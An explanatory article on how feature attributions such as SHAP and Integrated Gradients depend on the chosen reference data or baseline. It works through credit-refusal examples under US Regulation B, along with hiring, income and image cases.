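# How Feature Attributions Depend on Reference Data and Subgroups

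## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides a predictive model's output for a given case among the model's inputs, or features, with one number for each. Features may be the income and debts of a loan applicant, the results of a blood test or the pixels of a photograph. Attributions became popular because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to see why a particular output is high or low by inspecting the model itself. Dozens of attribution methods now exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that none is free of assumptions.

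For example, an applicant who is refused credit wants to know which facts counted against the application, and US law requires the lender to give some answer. Under section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B, quoted in the BankersOnline forum thread *reg b adverse action*, the lender must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. Saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. However, the regulation's appendix of sample forms, which the website CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

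If a model produced the score, someone has to extract the principal reasons from the model, and a feature can count against an applicant only in comparison with some reference. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 45,000 dollars. Compared with the average applicant, who earns 40,000, this applicant's income raises the score by 10 points. Compared with the average accepted applicant, who earns 60,000, the same income lowers the score by 30 points under the same model.

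Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should be instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need for a comparison to ordinary blame, since people who blame a cause have in mind a situation without it. The comparison should also suit the question. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of a student whose work got a B+ from grading software. Comparing it with the work that got an A- is more useful to the student than comparing it with all the submitted work.

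### References and groups

An attribution compares the explained input with a *reference*. A single-input reference, such as a black image or the average applicant, is called a *baseline*. For tabular data, the reference is more often a *background sample*, a set of rows over which the software averages. The *reference group* is the population from which those rows come, such as all applicants or only accepted ones.

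The *explained group* is the set of people whose attributions an analyst averages into a summary. For example, a bank could explain its decisions on applicants under 25 by comparing each of them with accepted applicants of every age. The applicants under 25 are then the explained group, and the accepted applicants are the reference group. The bank could change either group without changing the other.

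### The Shapley value

Many attributions for tabular data use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the proceeds. The best-known version is SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that began with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

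The calculation needs a *value function*, a rule for what the model outputs when only some features count as known. Let $S$ be the set of known features. Then $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the values of the explained input and the rest come from the reference:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, $R$ is a random row from the reference data, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. Some versions draw only rows that fit the known features, which matters when features are correlated. The value $v$ is the average output on the reference data when no features are known, and $f(x)$ when all of them are.

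Now let the features become known one at a time, and record how much $v$ changes as each one enters. The amounts depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. For $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction before it is the probability that, in a random order of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey say exact calculation is practical only up to about 20 features when the model's form is unknown. With more features, software samples some of the orders or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

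Merrick and Taly describe a model that a moving company uses to help decide whom to hire. The model has two features, few enough to calculate the attributions by hand. It outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. The attributions explain the model's output for a man who lifts well, with all applicants as the reference.

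With neither feature known, $v$ is 0.5, the average output. If only his sex is known, $v$ is still 0.5, because half the applicants who supply the missing lifting value are good lifters. If only his lifting is known, $v$ is 0.9, because nine in ten applicants are male. With both known it is 1. There are two orders:

- Sex enters first and adds 0; lifting then adds 0.5.
- Lifting enters first and adds 0.4; sex then adds 0.1.

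The averages are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for being a good lifter.

### What the reference fixes

The two numbers add up to 0.5, and they had to. In every order the steps lead from the average output on the reference to the output for this applicant, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy; other names for it are completeness and efficiency. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ with independent features, they get the attribution $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, which is the income calculation from the beginning of this section. These attributions sum to $f(x)$ only when added to the average output, $b + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[x_j]$, but Lundberg and Lee mistakenly give the starting value as $b$.

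The reference data therefore determine the sum of the attributions as well as each feature's share of it. In a model of default risk that Merrick and Taly trained on data from the company Lending Club, a refused applicant with a high income had a score of 0.28. The average score was 0.14 over all applications and 0.05 over accepted ones. The applicant's attributions thus sum to 0.14 when the reference is all applications and 0.23 when it is accepted applications.

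In the hiring model the total and the shares both move, although the applicant and his output of 1 stay the same:

| Reference | Average output | Total to divide | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not male, not a good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male, not a good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All four combinations in equal parts | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

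The figures for all applicants are the average of the figures for the three kinds of applicant, weighted by 10%, 40% and 50%. Merrick and Taly prove that, for any model, an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member alone. The average can mislead. When they explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals, although it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the one-to-one comparisons. Its attributions were positive against some references and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled in the average.

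Advocates of the Shapley value often cite Shapley's proof that only his formula satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, features that contribute alike get equal shares, a feature that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game. The proof takes the value function as given, and every row of the table satisfies all four conditions, so the proof doesn't help in choosing a reference.

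Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like the row for all applicants. The model treats sex and lifting symmetrically, and this applicant meets both requirements, but sex gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. Merrick and Taly find this unintuitive and explain it by how common each value is in the data. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and see no problem, since a value far from its average does more to move the output away from the average. Their reading seems right for explaining why this man's output differs from the typical applicant's, because being male sets him apart from only a tenth of applicants. But someone checking the model for sex discrimination would be badly mistaken to read 0.05 as a sign that sex hardly matters, because the model recommends no women at all.

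People who work with these explanations may not notice such mistakes. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces absent features. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw either an explanation from one of the versions or no explanation. No version improved performance, but explanations made participants more confident in their decisions.

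### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients is one of two other methods that often come up alongside SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it for neural networks. It follows a straight line from a baseline to the explained input and adds up the model's gradients, the output's rates of change with respect to each feature, along the way. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the input. A gradient taken only at the input could miss a feature entirely, because the output may have changed a lot along that line and then levelled off.

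*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME. The method makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. The coefficients describe the original model's behavior near that one input, and a feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere.

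### One prediction and many

All of these methods explain a single output. To describe a model's behaviour over a whole explained group, analysts usually compute the attributions of every member and average their sizes, ignoring the signs. For $n$ people, the *mean absolute attribution* of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

We remove the signs before averaging because positive and negative Shapley values would otherwise cancel. With the value function above, swapping the explained input and a single reference input reverses the sign of every Shapley value. So if the explained group and the reference group are the same population, the average of the signed values is exactly zero for every feature.

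In the hiring model, with all applicants as the reference data, men who lift well get attributions of 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. Men who do not lift well get 0 and -0.5, and applicants who are neither male nor good lifters get -0.25 for each feature. Across all applicants, the mean absolute attribution is 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. Lifting therefore looks nine times as important as sex overall, although the two features count equally for applicants who are not male.

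A mean absolute attribution also combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. A feature that changes the output by 1 for one person in a hundred, and by nothing for the others, has the same mean of 0.01 as a feature that changes it by 0.01 for everyone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a model of mortality risk with 79 features and data on 14,407 people from a US health survey. The paper adds a plot with one dot per person to the usual bar chart of averages. The dots show the direction of effects, such as the higher predicted risk of men. They also show long tails, where some medical measurements that ranked low on average greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people.

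### Attribution and cause

A large attribution does not necessarily mean that a feature is a cause, and a zero attribution does not prove that a feature does not matter. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model does not depend on gets exactly zero under the value function above, whatever the reference. But a feature the model does depend on can also get zero. For example, when the reference is a man who is not a good lifter, being male gets zero, although the model requires it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe another way this can happen in causal versions of the Shapley value. A feature can raise the output when added to some sets of features and lower it when added to others, and these changes can cancel out. They do not argue that this is common in practice.

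Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish several things people mean when they call a feature relevant. The model's formula may depend on the feature, the feature may carry information about the outcome that the other features lack, leaving it out may make predictions worse, or changing it in the world may change the outcome. A feature can be relevant in one of these senses but not in another. If a lender's file records income twice and the model averages the two entries, the formula depends on both, but neither contains information that the other lacks. If losing a job leads to default only by lowering income, job loss is a cause of default but adds no information once the lender knows the borrower's income.

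Shapley values computed with the value function above describe the model's formula. When Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes of the output, they mean the numbers that go into the computer and the number that comes out. They set aside how income, debt and default affect one another in the world. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions support causal claims about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that users seldom state these assumptions. For example, an attribution can show that the income entry lowered an applicant's score by 30 points relative to accepted applicants. If the applicant takes a second job, the income entry will rise, but the number of recently opened accounts or the length of time with one employer may also change, and the new score will depend on all of them.

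## How the reference group changes the reasons given for a decision

A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal can take them from the attributions, starting with the feature that lowered the score most. In a linear model it is easy to check by hand how the reference affects that list. Let the model be

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

When feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of known features, its term changes from $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$, the average over the reference, to $w_i x_i$. The other terms stay as they were, so

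$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i])$$

The step has the same size in every order, so it equals the Shapley value $\phi_i$. This is Lundberg and Lee's formula for independent features, but the derivation also works for correlated features, as long as the software fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The reference affects the Shapley values only through the average of each feature.

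### A credit score with three features

Suppose a lender calculates a score as 4 × income + 2 × credit history − 5 × number of late payments, with income in tens of thousands of dollars and credit history in years. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 32. An applicant with an income of $40,000, a credit history of 3 years and 1 late payment scores 17, so the lender refuses the application.

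The average applicant has an income of 5, a history of 8 years and 2 late payments. The applicants who barely passed, with exactly 32 points, average 6, 4 and 0. In points, the comparison looks like this:

| | Income | Credit history | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 16 | 6 | −5 | 17 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 16 | −10 | 26 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 24 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
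| Attribution against all applicants | −4 | −10 | +5 | −9 |
| Attribution against those who barely passed | −8 | −2 | −5 | −15 |

Both rows explain the same model's refusal of the same applicant. When the reference group is all applicants, the main reason for the refusal is a short credit history, and the late payment counts in the applicant's favor because the average applicant has two. When the reference group is applicants who barely passed, the main reason is income, the late payment counts against the applicant, and credit history hardly matters.

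If a lender switches from reference $A$ to reference $B$, the attribution of feature $i$ changes by $w_i(\mathbb{E}[A_i] - \mathbb{E}[B_i])$. This change doesn't depend on the applicant's own values, so switching from all applicants to those who barely passed changes every applicant's attributions by the same −4, +8 and −10 points. As a result, credit history will appear less often as a reason in the lender's letters, and late payments will appear more often. An attribution changes sign when the applicant's value lies between the two averages, as one late payment lies between zero and two. Someone with three late payments would get −5 against all applicants and −15 against those who barely passed, so late payments would count against that person either way.

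The two lists also differ in how useful they are to someone who wants to reapply. Suppose the applicant addresses both reasons from the comparison with all applicants by reaching the average income of 5 and the average history of 8 years. The new score is 31, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant instead matches the three feature averages of those who barely passed, the score is 32 and the lender accepts. In a linear model, an applicant who matches a reference group's average on every feature, including any where the applicant was better, always gets that group's average score, which is 26 for all applicants and 32 for those who barely passed.

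### What US law accepts

In October 1982, long before SHAP existed, the Federal Reserve (then responsible for Regulation B) issued an interpretation that accepted both of these reference groups. Some consumer commenters feared that the flexibility could mask discrimination. The example suggests one way this could happen. A lender that tolerates late payments from some applicants but not others might prefer not to mention them in its refusal letters, since a refused applicant who reads "late payments" could find out that other people with late payments got loans. By comparing this applicant with all applicants, the lender can keep late payments off the list of reasons without stating anything false.

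The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011 and reissued it that December as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Both methods are still in the version of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under comment 9(b)(2)-5, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score or for all applicants. For a score that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly the negative attributions in the table.

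Neither method is required, and a lender may use any other that produces results "substantially similar to either of these methods." Whichever method it uses, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. There is no required number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

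In the worked example, the two approved methods fail the similarity test when compared with each other. A lender that gives two reasons would name credit history and income under the first method, but income and late payments under the second. The main reason differs, and the first method counts late payments in the applicant's favor. Since a new method has to resemble only one of the two, a wide range of results could pass. For example, a reference made up of equal parts of both groups gives −6 for income, −6 for history and 0 for late payments. The commentary has no measure of similarity to determine whether that is close enough to the first method's −4, −10 and +5.

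The test excludes some references. If the lender compared the applicant with zero on every feature, the attributions would be +16, +6 and −5, and the single late payment would be the only reason for the refusal, which neither approved method would report. A reference group restricted to applicants of the same sex or race would also have to pass the test. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not help to choose between the approved methods, because the late payment is a principal reason when the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, but not a reason when the comparison is with all applicants.

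The CFPB later issued Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms, but withdrew both on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a violation by claiming its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The withdrawal covered 67 documents in all. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not dispute what the documents had said and left open whether it would reinstate some of them. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

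The regulation and its commentary remain in force, so lenders still have the same choice of reference groups. Applicants may not learn which group a lender chose, even under new state rules. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. But applicants cannot tell from their own data which averages the bank used for comparison.

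### When features interact

Both approved methods require a separate score for each factor. Many machine-learning models have no such scores because the effect of one feature depends on the others. A lender could use Shapley values in place of these scores, but it could not directly show that the results are substantially similar to those of the approved methods, which give no results for such models.

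Interaction also makes the choice of reference harder. Fixing the reference's output, for instance at the passing score, determines the sum of the attributions but not the individual attributions, as a model with two features shows. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and we want to explain the output of 3 at the input (3, 1). The baselines (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have an output of 2, so in both cases the attributions must add up to 1.

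With the baseline (1, 2), the two orders give different steps:

- If $x_1$ enters first, the output rises from 2 to 6, and $x_2$ then lowers it to 3. The steps are +4 and −3.
- If $x_2$ enters first, the output falls from 2 to 1, and $x_1$ then raises it to 3. The steps are −1 and +2.

The averages are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. With the baseline (2, 1), $x_2$ already has the value it has in the explained input, so it gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1. Depending on the baseline, $x_2$ either counts strongly against the output or doesn't count at all, even though both baselines have the same output.

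Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, gives the general reason the reference group matters. The reference's average output determines the value function only when no features are known. Once some are known, the value depends on the whole distribution of the reference inputs.

In a linear model, the attributions depend only on the reference group's average for each feature, but applicants with the same score can still be very different. Suppose that for every applicant who barely passed with an income of 3 and a history of 10 years, three others barely passed with an income of 7 and a history of 2 years. All of them have no late payments and score 32 points. Their average income is 6 and their average history is 4 years, as in the table. Compared with one of the low-income applicants, the refused applicant gets +4 for income and −14 for credit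 history. Compared with one of the high-income applicants, the refused applicant gets −12 for income and +2 for credit history. The −2 for credit history in the table is the average of one −14 and three +2s, so it doesn't match a comparison with any applicant in the group.

### Each reference answers a different question

Merrick and Taly conclude from cases like these that an attribution is a contrastive explanation, meaning an explanation of why this output occurred rather than some others. They cite work in cognitive psychology arguing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal ones. What counts as normal depends on who is asking and why, so they think the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, and software should not treat it as a technical setting.

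They applied this to the refused Lending Club applicant from the previous section. A positive attribution raises the predicted risk of default and so counts against the applicant:

| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
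| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.0007 on either side, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences. A letter with two reasons would be the same under both references, but one with three or four would differ because debt, credit score and income appear only in the comparison with accepted applications. The change is milder than in the worked example and involves one applicant, whom Merrick and Taly picked because the refusal was surprising.

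A contrastive reading can make any reference look legitimate, since each one answers some question, but it may be a question nobody would ask. Merrick and Taly also explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. They tried a reference that gives equal weight to all possible values of each feature, however rare. Capital gains then received −0.79, nearly the whole attribution. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. With the actual data as the reference, capital gains received −0.03. The calculation with equal weights was correct, but it compared this person with a population in which almost everyone has capital gains.

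People often assume that changing the reference also reorders the features for a model as a whole. In *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection*, Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two classes of points that an ideal classifier can separate using only the first of two features. They report mean absolute attributions for the two features of 0 and 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁷ when the reference is all the data, and 4.613 and 0.785 when it is the correctly classified points of one class. They conclude that the ranking has reversed.

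The first pair of numbers can't be mean absolute attributions, as they are labeled. If the mean absolute attribution of both features were zero, every attribution would be zero, and the model would give the same output for every point. The numbers look like averages of signed attributions, which always cancel when the explained group and the reference are the same data. The tiny remainder is about the size of a computer's rounding error. Rankings over a whole group may well depend on the reference, but this example does not demonstrate it.

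### Proposals for choosing a reference

The reference group is usually all the data, or a random sample of it. Comparing a case with this group shows how it differs from the typical one, and doesn't require a decision threshold. But in credit decisions, the group includes other refused applicants. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) points out that a feature can then look protective merely because the applicant's value is better than the typical one, as the late payment did in the worked example. This may interest the model's developers, but it doesn't tell the applicant what led to the refusal.

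Averaging over everyone can also hide opposite effects, as with the hour of the day in the bicycle example. In the income model, education had an attribution of −0.01 for the well-educated person when the reference group was all the data. When Merrick and Taly sorted the one-to-one comparisons into five clusters, education's attribution was +0.08 against a cluster with 28% of the references and −0.47 against another with 2%. They recommend checking how much the individual comparisons vary before relying on their average.

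**A point on the decision boundary.** *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single baseline for neural networks, an input for which the model's output equals the decision-maker's threshold. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the threshold. Many inputs have that output, so the paper narrows the choice by setting every feature that raises the output to the same percentile, p, and every feature that lowers it to 100 − p. In the credit example, the baseline might be at the 70th percentile for income and history and at the 30th for late payments.

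The algorithm finds the point by starting with the least favorable value of every feature and raising the percentile until the output reaches the threshold. Izzo and colleagues prove that such a point exists for a network with a single layer if its output changes continuously and always in the same direction with each feature, and if the features have continuous distributions. A count of late payments doesn't meet the last condition because it can only be a whole number. For networks with more layers, they repeat the search backwards through the network, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They leave regression models to future work.

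Izzo and colleagues tested the decision-boundary baseline on artificial data and on data about credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. In one test, they replaced the features that an explanation ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it got. The decision-boundary baseline did best on the credit card data, and a reference drawn from the whole dataset did best on the artificial data. They conclude that the two rank features about equally well.

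In their other test, only their baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both datasets as they removed features. Only the steadiness of the fall is informative, because a model at its 50% threshold has zero confidence by definition. The case for this baseline is therefore that the total is easy to interpret, not that it gives better rankings.

**Similar applicants who were accepted.** Albini and colleagues choose a separate reference group for each applicant, made up of counterfactuals, which are inputs close to the applicant's that lead to the opposite decision. In their experiments, these were the 100 nearest training cases with a different prediction. Someone with new accounts and no mortgage is thus compared with accepted people in a similar position, not with homeowners who have had accounts for decades. An attribution doesn't show whether the applicant should raise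 or lower a feature, so they add an arrow from the applicant's value towards the neighbors' average.

To test the method, they simulated refused applicants who changed only the features that an explanation listed as most important. They measured the size of a change by how many percentiles it moved the applicant through the distribution of each feature before the decision flipped. They used up to 4,000 refused cases from each of three datasets, two on credit and one on wine quality. On all three, their reference group led to the smaller change more often than the whole training set, the cases with the opposite label or the cases with the opposite prediction.

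Two details of the test favor the new method. First, the simulated applicants who used it got arrows based on their own neighbors, while the others shared one arrow per feature, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the better arrows and not from the reference. Second, the test measures how easily an applicant can reverse a decision, which is what the counterfactual reference is designed for, so it cannot show that this reference is better for other purposes. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how real people would react to an explanation. Their experiments also do not show how often the two Regulation B methods would give different reasons, because none of their references is limited to applicants just above the passing score.

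Comparing people with their neighbors also has drawbacks. Suppose the accepted applicants closest to the one in the worked example average an income of 4, a history of 9 years and no late payments, which gives a score of 34 points. The attributions are then 0 for income, −12 for history and −5 for late payments. Income disappears from the reasons because the neighbors earn the same, even though the model gives the applicant 4 points less for income than the average applicant. Someone who cannot earn more may want exactly this explanation. But a regulator who reads many such letters could not tell how much income matters to the lender, and two refused applicants could not compare their reasons, since each letter uses a different reference. The attributions also depend on how the lender measures closeness and how many neighbors it uses. Albini and colleagues found that the best number ranged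 from 10 to 100, depending on the dataset.

Hentschel builds the reference from observed cases whose predictions are all close to a neutral value, normally the model's average output. The software takes a fixed number of cases nearest to that value, then shifts the selection slightly until their average prediction matches it as closely as possible. Everyone gets the same reference, and repeating the procedure with the same model and data gives the same result.

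Using cases with neutral predictions as the reference gives different attributions from using all the data, even though the average output is the same. Hentschel shows this with the model $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2. When $x_1$ has its typical value of 0, the output reaches 2 only if $x_2$ is 1, so the cases with neutral predictions tend to have a high $x_2$. Over the whole population, the attributions average 0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$, while both averages would be zero if the reference were all the data. Hentschel regards this as structure that the usual reference hides. But it also means that a person whose $x_2$ is exactly average gets an attribution of −0.56 for it. For example, an applicant with a credit history of average length could read in a credit letter that it counted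 against the application, because people with ordinary scores tend to have longer histories.

Hentschel uses the same example to criticize baselines that consist of one constructed point. He places such a point where both features are about 1.62. The output there is 2, but few observations are nearby, and the average attributions grow to 1.68 and −1.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Izzo and colleagues, whose existence proof does not cover a model in which the output first falls and then rises with $x_1$. But it also shows that, outside the conditions of the proof, the rule of equal percentiles may not single out one baseline. When both features are about −0.62, they are also at the same percentile as each other, and the output is again 2. With that point as the baseline, the average attributions would be roughly −0.62 and +0.62, so their signs would reverse.

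Hentschel describes several limits of the neutral reference. If few cases lie near the neutral value, the selection has to be wider and therefore less neutral. The calculation still combines some of the applicant's features with others from the reference, and these combinations may be unrealistic. The reference also depends on the model and dataset, so retraining the model can change it.

For credit refusals, the choice of neutral value matters more than any of these. In the worked example, the average score is 26 and the passing score is 32. A reference of cases near 26 would consist entirely of people the lender also refused, so it would be a poor basis for explaining a refusal. Hentschel lets the user replace the average with a decision threshold. The reference would then be applicants with scores around 32. This is nearly the same group that the Federal Reserve accepted in 1982, which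 was applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

### When a disagreement is an error

Two lists of reasons can both be right if they come from different references. In the worked example, the refused applicant scored 10 points below the average applicant on credit history, but only 2 points below the applicants who barely passed.

Some disagreements between lists of attributions come from mistakes in the calculation. For any model, the attributions must add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the reference. In a linear model, changing the reference must also shift each feature's attribution, for every applicant, by the feature's weight times the difference between its two reference averages. If the same model, case, reference and method for unknown features give two different lists, at least one contains a calculation or sampling error.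 Passing these checks does not show that the reference was sensible, as the attribution of −0.79 to capital gains illustrates.

People can also describe a correct number wrongly. "Your late payment helped you" misdescribes the model, which deducts 5 points for every late payment. An accurate version would be "You had one late payment, and the average applicant has two, which gained you 5 points by comparison." The effect of a specific change does not depend on the reference group. With no late payments, this applicant would score 22 instead of 17.

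Finally, a correct attribution may not answer the applicant's question. An applicant who asks why the lender refused wants to know what separated the application from a successful one. The applicants who barely passed are a better reference for that than all applicants, because a person can reach the overall average on every feature and still be 6 points short of passing. The overall average is better suited to a developer who wants to know what is unusual about a case. Regulation B accepts either group for the letter to the applicant, so the reasons in a lawful letter may not answer the applicant's question well.

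Merrick and Taly would let the person who wants the explanation choose the reference group, but in practice the lender does. If the lender uses the same group for everyone, applicants can at least compare their letters. If it chooses a group case by case, two people with identical applications may receive different main reasons, even though both letters will pass every arithmetical check.

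## Baselines for neural networks

A lender can compare an applicant with other applicants, but there is no equally obvious comparison for a photograph or a brain recording. Explanations of neural networks therefore often use a single artificial baseline, such as a black image. Much of the research on choosing a baseline concerns Integrated Gradients.

### From baseline to attribution

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

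$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the baseline $x'$.
2. Interpolate between the baseline and the input. The point is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, halfway at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the input at $\alpha = 1$. If the baseline is black, the photograph gradually brightens.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to feature $i$ at each point, and average these gradients.
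4. Multiply the average by $x_i - x'_i$, the amount by which the feature differs from the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why the path matters with a function that equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ produced the output. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The attribution is the average gradient, 0.5, times the change in input, 2, which gives 1, the whole difference in output. With a baseline of 1.5, the gradient is zero along the whole path, so the attribution is 0.

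A computer can only approximate the integral, using a finite number of points. Five equally spaced points ending at $x = 2$ give 0.8 in this example, and 25 points give 0.96. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 points for images.

### Features that match the baseline

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ creates a blind spot. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its attribution is exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on it. Take the model $f = 10 - x_1 + x_2$ and the input (0, 3), where the output is 13. The gradients are −1 and +1 everywhere, so the calculation is short:

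| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 0 × (−1) = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | −5 × (−1) = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 8 |

Suppose $x_1$ is the number of late payments and an applicant has none. The attribution to $x_1$ is zero with the baseline (0, 0), but with the baseline (5, 0), the lack of late payments becomes the main reason given for the applicant's high score.

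In a photograph of a black dog, a black baseline assigns zero attribution to the black parts of the coat, even if the network uses them to recognize the dog. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations use zero by default, although black pixels can be features of an image.

Methods with no explicit baseline can have the same blind spot. One popular method multiplies each input value by the gradient at the input. Cui and Fan (2026) show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that this is Integrated Gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero.

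### What counts as absent

A baseline determines what it means for a feature to be absent. The common choices for images and signals give quite different meanings:

| Baseline | What is absent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black image or zero signal | Light, or any signal at all | Dark pixels get nothing |
| Average of the data | Any departure from the average | The average may resemble no real case |
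| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail | The inside of an evenly colored area gets almost nothing |
| Random noise | Structure, such as shapes or rhythms | The result depends on the random draw |
| Case from the opposite class | Whatever distinguishes the two classes | Someone has to choose the class and the case |
| Cases sampled from the data | The values particular to this input | Some samples may share the feature in question |

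A "zero" baseline can also mean different inputs. If the software first rescales every feature to have an average of zero, the "zero" baseline is the average input rather than a black image.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, argue that the baseline in cancer diagnosis should come from the opposite class. Their model divides a microscope slide into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers before classifying the slide. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the model, the dataset average leans towards the more common class, and randomly chosen patches may come from slides that contain a tumor. To explain a tumor slide, they therefore take baseline patches from slides without tumors. This suits a pathologist who wants to know what separates the slide from healthy tissue, but it would be less suitable for comparing two kinds of tumor.

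### How much the baseline changes

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with the network ResNet18. Their score, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance, and its score is lower the faster the network's confidence falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and its score is higher the faster confidence rises.

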